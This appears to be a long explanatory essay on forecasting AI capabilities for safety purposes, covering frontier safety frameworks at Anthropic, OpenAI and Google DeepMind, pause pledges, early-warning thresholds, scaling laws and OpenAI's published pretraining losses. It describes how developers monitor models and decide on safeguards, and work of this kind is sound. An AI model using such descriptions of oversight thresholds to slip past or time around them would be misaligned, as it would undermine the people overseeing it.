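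Anthropic now plans safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it publicly grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal set in February 2026 to find ways past the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic aimed to do this by 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026. A dated goal is easier to check than a promise about a future capability. But this goal has no stated link to when a model will need the safeguard, so meeting it on time doesn't show that the safeguard came soon enough.

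The pause pledge changed the most. Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Its pledge to delay now covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research, and applies in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
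- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Crossing a biological-weapons threshold alone does not trigger this pledge. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against that risk, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. The new pledge also requires a harder forecast than the old one, because Anthropic must judge what its competitors will soon be able to build, with much less evidence than it has about its own models.

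### OpenAI's levels and Google DeepMind's alerts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of its policy, lists forecasting catastrophic risks among its purposes, along with tracking, evaluating and protecting against them. OpenAI promised to strengthen its security if a model reached, or was forecast to reach, "high" risk. It also planned to run tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled.

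OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the capability levels to two, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards while developing it.

The Critical level depends far more on forecasting than the High level does. OpenAI can finish training a High model, test it and hold back the release while it completes the safeguards. A model could reach Critical partway through training, and the protections for development should already exist by then. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI first designated a model, GPT-6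 Astra, as Critical in September. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. It also says it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and uses "early warning evaluations" to judge how close a model is to them. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets an alert threshold designed to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level therefore has to cover the time between assessments. Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggests the buffer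 has become too small. As in the formula above, faster growth requires an earlier trigger, but Google DeepMind gives no numbers.

An alert leads to a closer look by internal and external experts and then to a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the experts conclude that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold instead. That is sensible after a false alarm, but it could also let the company explain away a real warning, especially since outsiders don't know where the threshold was.

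Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level. It may wait to choose others until the model reaches that level, because it cannot always anticipate which will be appropriate. Waiting works for a classifier that engineers can retrain in weeks, but not for a secure data centre, which takes longer to build.

### Precursory capabilities as earlier warnings

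A single threshold gives a company only one chance to notice the danger. Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and related risks, proposed adding earlier stages based on precursory capabilities. A precursory capability is a skill a model needs before it can do something more dangerous. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) summarises the proposal, which arranges these skills in zones, from basic abilities to the "red line" of unacceptable risk. Companies could attach a safeguard to each zone, so that protections increase from one zone to the next.

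Karnofsky's weapons example shows how this might work. If the experiments with human experts showed that novices fail mainly because they can't tell what has gone wrong, then diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph might be a precursory capability. A company could start building stronger safeguards once a model could do that reliably, long before the model could guide someone through the whole project.

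Apollo Research also wants developers to tell government AI safety institutes about a precursory capability as soon as they find one, before they release the model. Each institute would then warn any others that could keep the information secure. For this to work, companies would need to agree on the stages. Apollo Research suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, begin that work, and that formal standards organisations might take it over later.

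The method works better for ruling danger out than for predicting when it will arrive. If a skill is necessary for a dangerous task, a model without it can't do the task. Once a model has the skill, the red line might be three months or ten years away, and only evidence about the rate of progress can narrow that range. Researchers may also be wrong about which skills are necessary, because a model could reach the same result another way. If one new model gains several of the skills at once, the company gets much less warning than the number of stages suggests.

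Two companies have adopted something similar. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation, after deciding that the level it had first set did not call for stronger safeguards. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels below some of its critical capability levels, with proportionate safeguards. These levels mark significant risks in their own right and also give the company a reason to act sooner.

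### Commitments that companies can rewrite

A common objection is that companies can change these commitments themselves, and may do so as soon as the commitments restrict what they can do. A forecast that a model will cross a threshold could then lead a company to change the threshold or weaken the commitment instead of preparing safeguards.

Anthropic's pause pledge is the best evidence for this. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first of its thresholds for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it dropped the unconditional pledge from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The timing doesn't show that the growing uncertainty caused the change.

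Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on all developers. If one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the paused developer loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

This is a serious argument, but it does not require giving up the pause as the default. Karnofsky's 2024 primer had already quoted METR's suggested wording for an escape clause. It would let a company keep going if others were building comparably dangerous models, but only after exhausting other options and while saying openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. The company would be expected to pause unless it could justify an exception, whereas Anthropic's current policy requires a pause only if certain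 conditions hold. The policy still requires some openness, since Anthropic must analyse its competitors in the Risk Report if it relies on them to justify continuing. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must approve the report.

OpenAI's 2025 clause is closer to METR's. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release anything above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models. The change is smaller than this suggests,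 because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards and so already allowed the release of a highly capable model with good enough safeguards.

Google DeepMind may also judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds what competitors apply to similar models. All three companies can therefore have weaker protections because a competitor's are weak. This makes it harder to predict from a company's policy what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.

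The reasons for the technical changes are more convincing. Anthropic admitted that it could not establish its sixfold buffer, and any such number depends heavily on a growth rate that is hard to know in advance. Keeping the number would have given a false impression of precision. The drawback is that outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic's judgement was sound, whereas they could, at least in principle, check whether it had retested after a fourfold increase.

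Companies have also paused when no published threshold clearly required it. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company was using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. In the same month OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some internal training.

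These decisions weaken the claim that companies will never accept a costly delay. But they are not if-then commitments, because nobody outside the company could have predicted them from a test result or held the company to them. Karnofsky saw voluntary promises as a way to try out rules that regulators could later enforce, and thought companies would eventually need stricter regulation than they would choose for themselves.

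## Predicting a large model from smaller training runs

A developer planning a large training run can first train a series of much smaller models in the same way and extrapolate from them. These runs provide the earliest evidence the developer can collect about the large model itself, since they require only the training method and a small fraction of the compute. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's loss accurately this way. Forecasting a model's capabilities has proved much harder, and the accuracy depends heavily on the task.

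### The loss law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the most widely used formula for predicting loss:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the loss at the end of pretraining, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as the model and its data grow.

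To find the five constants, researchers train many small models with different combinations of *N* and *D* and record the final losses. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) keeps only the best run for each combination, so that badly chosen training settings don't distort the fit. A program searches for the constants that bring the formula closest to these losses. Hoffmann and colleagues used a measure of closeness that gives outlying runs less influence than squared error would. The developer can then put the planned *N* and *D* into the formula.

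*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives constants for models trained on C4, a large collection of web text. Converted from logarithms and rounded, they are *E* = 1.87, *A* = 521, *B* = 1,488 and α = β = 0.3527. With these constants, the formula gives the following losses for a small model and a large one:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 70 billion |
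| Tokens | 20 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Irreducible loss | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Predicted loss | 2.57 | 2.03 |

The large model uses 4,900 times as much compute as the small one. Irreducible loss, *E*, makes up 73% of the small model's loss and 92% of the large one's, so the forecast depends mostly on *E*, which no small run can measure directly. A fit with *E* slightly too low can still match the small runs if the other constants compensate, but its forecasts will become less accurate as the models get larger.

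This seems to be a problem in practice. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula extrapolated poorly, and did worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widened. The formula is intended for the narrower task of choosing the best ratio of parameters to tokens for a fixed compute budget.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked at how small the fitted models can be. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. Success depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated weakly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small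 models are harder to tune because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. However, small runs need much less compute. One run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Careful tuning did not solve the problem with *E*. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the law to several separate samples of 128 runs, the fits agreed near the data but diverged further from it. They also compared two places to put a model's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a stable range. One design was better across the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate *E* for each design, the other design appeared to overtake it eventually, but when both shared the same *E*, the first design stayed ahead. The small runs could not settle which assumption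 was right.

Scaling laws have also misled many developers. *Small-Scale Experiments* recounts how Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a model's parameter count should grow much faster than its training data, which led developers to train on too little data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Other researchers traced the disagreement to details such as which parameters to count and how to tune the smaller models.

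### From loss to a test score

Nobody can tell from a predicted loss of 2.03 whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Forecasters therefore add a second step. They test the small models on a task, fit a curve that relates their scores to their losses, and read off the score at the loss they predict for the large model. A common choice is the S-shaped logistic curve, which Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, use as a baseline. With the signs arranged so that *k* is positive, it is:

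score = *b* + *a* / (1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

*b* is the score from guessing, and *b* + *a* is the highest score the curve can reach. *L*₀ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between them, and *k* sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls.

Forecasters can also extrapolate scores directly from compute, but predicting loss first, and then scores from loss, often gives a more stable fit. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, tended to score the same if they had reached the same pretraining loss. Some developers replace general loss with loss on the task itself, which is closer to what the test measures.

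An invented example shows how errors grow between the two steps. Suppose *a* is 70%, *L*₀ is 2.05, *k* is 20, and *b* is 25% because each test question has four options. At the large model's predicted loss of 2.03, the score would be about 67%. If the true loss were 2.08, about 2.5% higher, the score would be about 50%. The small model, with a loss of 2.57, would score 25%, the same as guessing. A researcher with only such models could not fit the curve unless fine-tuning them on the task made the skill appear early.

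### GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI wanted training to behave predictably because tuning so large a model by trial and error was not feasible. It fitted a scaling law for loss, *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is training compute and *c* is the irreducible loss, to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It then used the law to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and reported that it was highly accurate.

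OpenAI also used models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before training. The report shows the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

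These results are impressive, and they are more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards because OpenAI registered its predictions in advance. But the method depends on small models sometimes succeeding. OpenAI fitted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which it could not estimate when a model never solved a problem, so it limited the analysis to problems that every model solved at least once, given enough attempts. The method therefore can't predict abilities that small models lack completely, which may well include those a safety team most wants to know about.

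OpenAI also reported a harder case, Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. A model that learns to look at the outcome instead of the odds will then fail on a bad bet that happened to win. Earlier models started near chance and fell below it at around 10²² FLOP of training compute, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. A forecast extrapolated from the smaller models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse. If the task had measured a dangerous skill, that forecast would have failed to warn of the improvement.

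Outsiders can't reproduce the GPT-4 forecasts, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and data. Meta published more about Llama 3. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that scaling laws suggested this number of parameters was about right for Meta's compute budget.

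Meta also used scaling laws to choose its training data. For each candidate mix, it trained several small models and predicted how a large model would perform on that mix. It then trained a larger model on the most promising mix and tested that model on important benchmarks. Lourie, Hu and Cho count Llama 3 among the projects that forecast in two steps, first predicting the loss on the task and then using that loss to predict performance.

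Forecasts need to be more accurate for safety decisions than for choosing training data. A developer can choose the best of five data mixes by ranking them correctly, even if every predicted score is ten points too low. To judge whether a model will cross a capability threshold, the developer needs the predicted score itself to be about right.

Meta also found that a training method that helped a small model made little difference to a large one. The method was to end training on small amounts of high-quality data, including practice problems from two maths benchmarks. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0% on the school-level benchmark GSM8K and by 6.4% on the competition-level benchmark MATH, but the improvements in the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. Meta took this as a sign that the larger model was already good enough not to need the practice problems.

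### Why scores can jump while loss falls smoothly

In the earlier example of a task with ten independent steps, steady progress on each step looked like a sudden jump in the score. The chance of completing the task is the per-step reliability raised to the tenth power:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
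| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A tester who gives each model 100 attempts would probably see no successes at 0.50 and might well see none at 0.60. The model improves over that range, but by too little for the test to detect. The tester would need about 3,000 attempts at 0.50 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Researchers call abilities that seem to appear suddenly "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the most common definition to Wei and colleagues (2022), who catalogued 137 examples. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Performance stays near chance up to some scale, then rises well above chance.

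Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, steady improvement will look sudden, as in the table. If researchers give partial credit instead, or measure the probability the model assigns to the right answer, the curve often becomes smooth and easier to predict.

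Berti and colleagues conclude that smoother measures remove only some of the jumps. In some experiments, for example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point have scores that fall into two separate groups. Even a perfect forecaster could then give only the probability that a particular run will score in the higher group.

The "mirage" argument is also less reassuring to a regulator than it may seem, because a legal or company threshold usually concerns success at the whole task. A person who gets only nine of the ten steps of making a weapon right does not have a weapon. Karnofsky's suggested tripwire was a greater than 10% chance that a novice would succeed. If the task had ten independent steps, a model would pass that point at a per-step reliability of about 0.79. The danger would still appear quickly even if the underlying skill had improved smoothly.

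Still, the argument suggests a better way to forecast. A developer can predict reliability on each step, which changes smoothly, and then calculate the chance of completing the whole task. This would give some warning while the overall success rate was still close to zero. But small errors in the per-step forecast compound. If the forecast is 90% per step, give or take 5 percentage points, the chance of completing ten steps could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The developer also has to know how many steps there are and whether a mistake in one makes mistakes in the others more likely.

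Multiple-choice tests are hard to predict for a different reason, which Schaeffer and other colleagues identified in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other option. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 35%, but raises that of a wrong answer from 15% to 40%. It gets the question wrong even though the right answer has become more probable. To predict the score, a forecaster must therefore predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, as well as that of the right one. This matters for safety because many tests of dangerous knowledge are multiple-choice.

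### How often task scores scale predictably

To find out how common these problems are, Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted performance against loss for 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024). Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to follow a simple law. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, was very noisy or improved suddenly.

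The results also depended on seemingly minor choices. To compare models with different training data, researchers measure their loss on a shared body of text. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama data set seemed to improve faster on one question-answering task than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both studied, and on three of them the groups' models followed clearly different trends.

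The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and models, and some of the failures may be avoidable, so it is not a general success rate for forecasting. On a test of yes-or-no questions, for instance, one group found no trend because its models' losses covered too narrow a range, while the other group found one across a wider range. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better techniques might overcome the difficulties, but a developer can't assume that a new task will follow a simple law.

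A forecaster can get smoother results by averaging scores across many tasks, as Gadre and colleagues did. The average is useful for estimating a model's general quality, but it could easily hide a new dangerous skill among dozens of ordinary ones.

### When the training data stay the same

A more optimistic view is that loss determines capability as long as the pretraining data don't change. *Small-Scale Experiments* takes this claim from a 2025 paper by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same loss had the same capabilities even when their sizes, training settings and architectures differed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues checked it on several tasks easy enough for small models, including school science questions. Both designs they compared fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss.

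This would explain many of the reversals in the earlier study, which compared models with different training data. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) give further evidence in *Capability Salience Vector* that the data matter. They trained two series of models with the same architecture and data sources, but mixed the sources in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning.

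Other evidence suggests that loss does not always predict benchmark performance, even when the training data is held fixed. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company ByteDance trained models of different sizes on the same distribution of data. At the same training loss, smaller models could outperform larger ones on a Chinese exam benchmark. The schedule for lowering the learning rate also affected maths scores at equal loss. The groups may disagree partly because they measured different losses, since loss on the training data can fall through memorisation.

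Even if the claim is correct, it is of limited help with a new frontier model. It lets a developer infer one model's abilities from those of another model with the same loss, but a frontier run normally aims for a lower loss than any earlier model has reached on the same data, which leaves no model to compare it with. *Small-Scale Experiments* recommends relying on loss to researchers who want to improve a model rather than predict its abilities.

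Developers also change their training data from one generation to the next. Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, and adjusted the proportions of code, mathematics and other material. A company that wants its small and large models to share a data mix must therefore train a new series of small models for each new mix instead of reusing earlier results.

### Attempts to make the forecasts better

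Some of the error comes from the tests. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's score fluctuates near the end of training, when its real ability is hardly changing. In models with a billion parameters, these fluctuations made scores on one science test vary by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints. The researchers then used smaller models to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters on 30 tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. Noisier tests tended to have larger forecasting errors, with a correlation of 0.653, so noise statistically accounts for about 43% of the variation in error between tests.

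Heineman and colleagues got better predictions by averaging scores over several checkpoints, dropping noisy parts of a test, or replacing accuracy with a continuous measure based on probability. More than half of the variation remained unexplained, so less noisy tests will probably improve predictions without making every task predictable.

Xu and colleagues tried to account for the very different difficulty of questions within a benchmark. They trained eight models, the smallest with 122 million parameters, and used them to predict the performance of a ninth with 70 billion. Each small model attempted every question 100 times. The researchers grouped questions whose success rates rose in a similar way and set aside those with no usable trend. They then extrapolated each remaining group separately and combined the results to estimate the score on the full benchmark. The table compares this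 method's errors, in percentage points, with those of other methods on eight benchmarks.

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Predict loss, then convert it to a score | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| Extrapolate pass rates from compute, much as OpenAI did for GPT-4 | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Fit a curve made of several segments | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| Fit one exponential curve of score against compute | 3.10 | 6.00 |
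| Group questions by difficulty first | 1.55 | 2.68 |

The two-step method did worst on average, and the approach that had worked well on selected HumanEval problems was off by about five points on whole benchmarks. Grouping was much more accurate, but Xu and colleagues relied on the results of existing models to estimate the full score from the predictable questions. For many tasks, these reference models could include an outside model as large as Qwen2-72B. A developer building a model larger than any before it would have no comparable reference. Grouping was also less accurate for a model with a different architecture, where its average error was 3.11 points and its largest was 8.11.

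Most of these studies score a model on short-answer or multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied tasks where the model must write out a solution, which is closer to how someone would use it for real work. They used the public Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from each of the two maths benchmarks. In a backtest, they hid the result of the model trained with the most compute and predicted it from models trained with less.

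On the school-level problems, forecasts from compute were reliable when the largest model in the fit had used at least about 1/100 of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable. Within the reliable range, the error levelled off at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate, both with one attempt and with a hundred. If the true pass rate were 10%, an error of that size would put the forecast at about 8% or 13%, which is accurate enough for many safety decisions. By the 1/100 rule, a developer planning a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need a test run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is affordable, but a much larger experiment than OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's loss.

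Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues got a steadier fit by measuring how much probability each model gave to a correct worked solution, even when the model did not produce one itself. The constants relating this probability to the pass rate stayed stable when fitted to models trained with up to about 100,000 times less compute than the target, although the forecasts were no more accurate overall. Testers need a correct solution to measure against, which is a drawback for dangerous tasks. A laboratory might not want to write out a working procedure for making a pathogen, and no solution exists for a task that nobody has yet done.

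Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast scores from the records of 144 training runs, without assuming a formula. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though they gave the curves the true future loss. All of the curves' error therefore came from the step between loss and score. The curves' error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on familiar ones. The network also estimated its own uncertainty reasonably well, as its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

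The network's forecasts come later than the others because it needs results from the first 20% of the training run. In a 100-day run, the forecast would be ready on day 20. That leaves time to prepare tests or stop the run, but not to build a secure data centre.

### Dangerous tasks and frontier models

These controlled tests covered exam questions, school mathematics, common sense and short programs, but no dangerous capabilities. Gadre and colleagues list a test under "safety", but it measures social bias. Skill at attacking computer systems or planning a biology experiment may scale as predictably as skill at school mathematics, but these studies don't show that it does.

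Testing this would be difficult, because fitting a scaling law requires a score from every small model in the series. Nobody is likely to repeat a long laboratory study with novices for eight models, most of them too weak to help. Developers would probably have to forecast scores on sets of questions or short automated tasks instead, and then judge what those scores mean for the real activity.

The public studies also use much less compute than frontier developers do. The largest Pythia run took about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. The European threshold of 10²⁵ is more than 450 times higher, and Llama 3's largest model used roughly 1,800 times as much. The ByteDance test came closer, with a 70-billion-parameter model. Errors on a new frontier model could be larger than in these backtests, particularly if the developer also changes its data or architecture.

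The methods also mostly leave out the gains from post-training, which have become more important since 2023. That year, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training.

Frontier companies are best placed to test these methods at full scale because they already train the small models and later see how the large one performs. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 report that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal. If companies published such predictions, including those for dangerous capabilities, outsiders could count how many were right.

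## Pretraining loss as a shared warning measure

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, figures that AI companies normally keep secret. In the accompanying post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and should agree on limits based partly on it. Loss has a practical advantage over a capability test as a trigger for safeguards, because a developer can forecast it before a large run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and follow it throughout training. The relationship between a particular loss and a model's capabilities is much less clear.

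### The series from GPT-3.5 onwards

Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. For a text of *T* tokens it is:

log-perplexity = −(1/*T*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_T)

Each *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

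OpenAI does not state the base of the logarithm. The conversions here assume the natural logarithm because OpenAI equates log-perplexity with cross-entropy loss, which usually uses that base, as in *Perplexity*, an entry in the company ZeroEntropy's glossary. If OpenAI used base 2, GPT-4's perplexity would be 1.88 instead of 2.48.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the right token | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
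|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next window | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% | New abilities, not specified |

The probabilities are geometric averages. Small differences between them multiply over a long text. For a typical 100-token passage, the model at 0.76 gives the actual text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

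The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to the Hindustan Times, and OpenAI kept it out of the training data. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on the loss on this text when it judges its pretraining. He concedes that skill at predicting code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on. All the figures are for base models, which have had no post-training. The series extends to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model with an even lower loss.

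### A forecast that names no capability

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the series, excluding the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

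At the faster rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the slower rate, it would take almost three years to reach 0.70. A company that needs a year to prepare its safeguards would be late at the faster rate but have ample time at the slower one. The faster rate is based on less than ten months of models.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not establish what the model could do. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between losses of 0.70 and 0.68, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also says it was not clear beforehand that the earlier abilities would appear at the losses where they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which losses.

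So OpenAI attached the capability labels to the series after it had seen the models. The labels support at most a general expectation that a much lower loss will bring something new. That expectation would be hard to prove wrong, since Pachocki gives no probability and no test for what counts as transformative.

His best example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and it began to get groundbreaking results once it upgraded to the model at about 0.76. He thinks research on pretraining could see a similar burst "as soon as 2027", as AI systems find simple ideas that people have missed. If so, loss would fall faster than any line fitted to past models would predict, and the forecast would be wrong when developers most needed it.

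In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) accepts the story about mathematics but questions what it proves. Almost everything about AI models improves with time, so loss and mathematical skill would improve together even if they had little to do with each other. The controlled studies of small models are better evidence of a connection because they compare models trained in the same way, while OpenAI's series compares models that differ in age, data and post-training.

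### Three years in which loss barely moved

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, although nearly three years separated them. During that time OpenAI developed reasoning models, which it trains to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* claims significant improvements in general intelligence, understanding long documents and using software tools. Pachocki lists among the weaknesses of his measure that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without changing its loss.

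A regulator who watched only pretraining loss from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that very little was happening and missed a major warning.

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shows the opposite error. It was an exception to the flat stretch, and Mowshowitz puts its loss close to that of GPT-5.5, a much later model. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said at the time that it had performed as projections from earlier models predicted, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. But many people found it disappointing. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Disappointment over its coding is awkward for the measure, because OpenAI calculates the loss on code.

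The flat stretch was also partly developers' choice. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer, this was because companies were short of chips and had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the newer figures as evidence that pretraining could still yield gains. If a chip shortage led developers to shift effort from pretraining to post-training, a limit on loss presumably would too.

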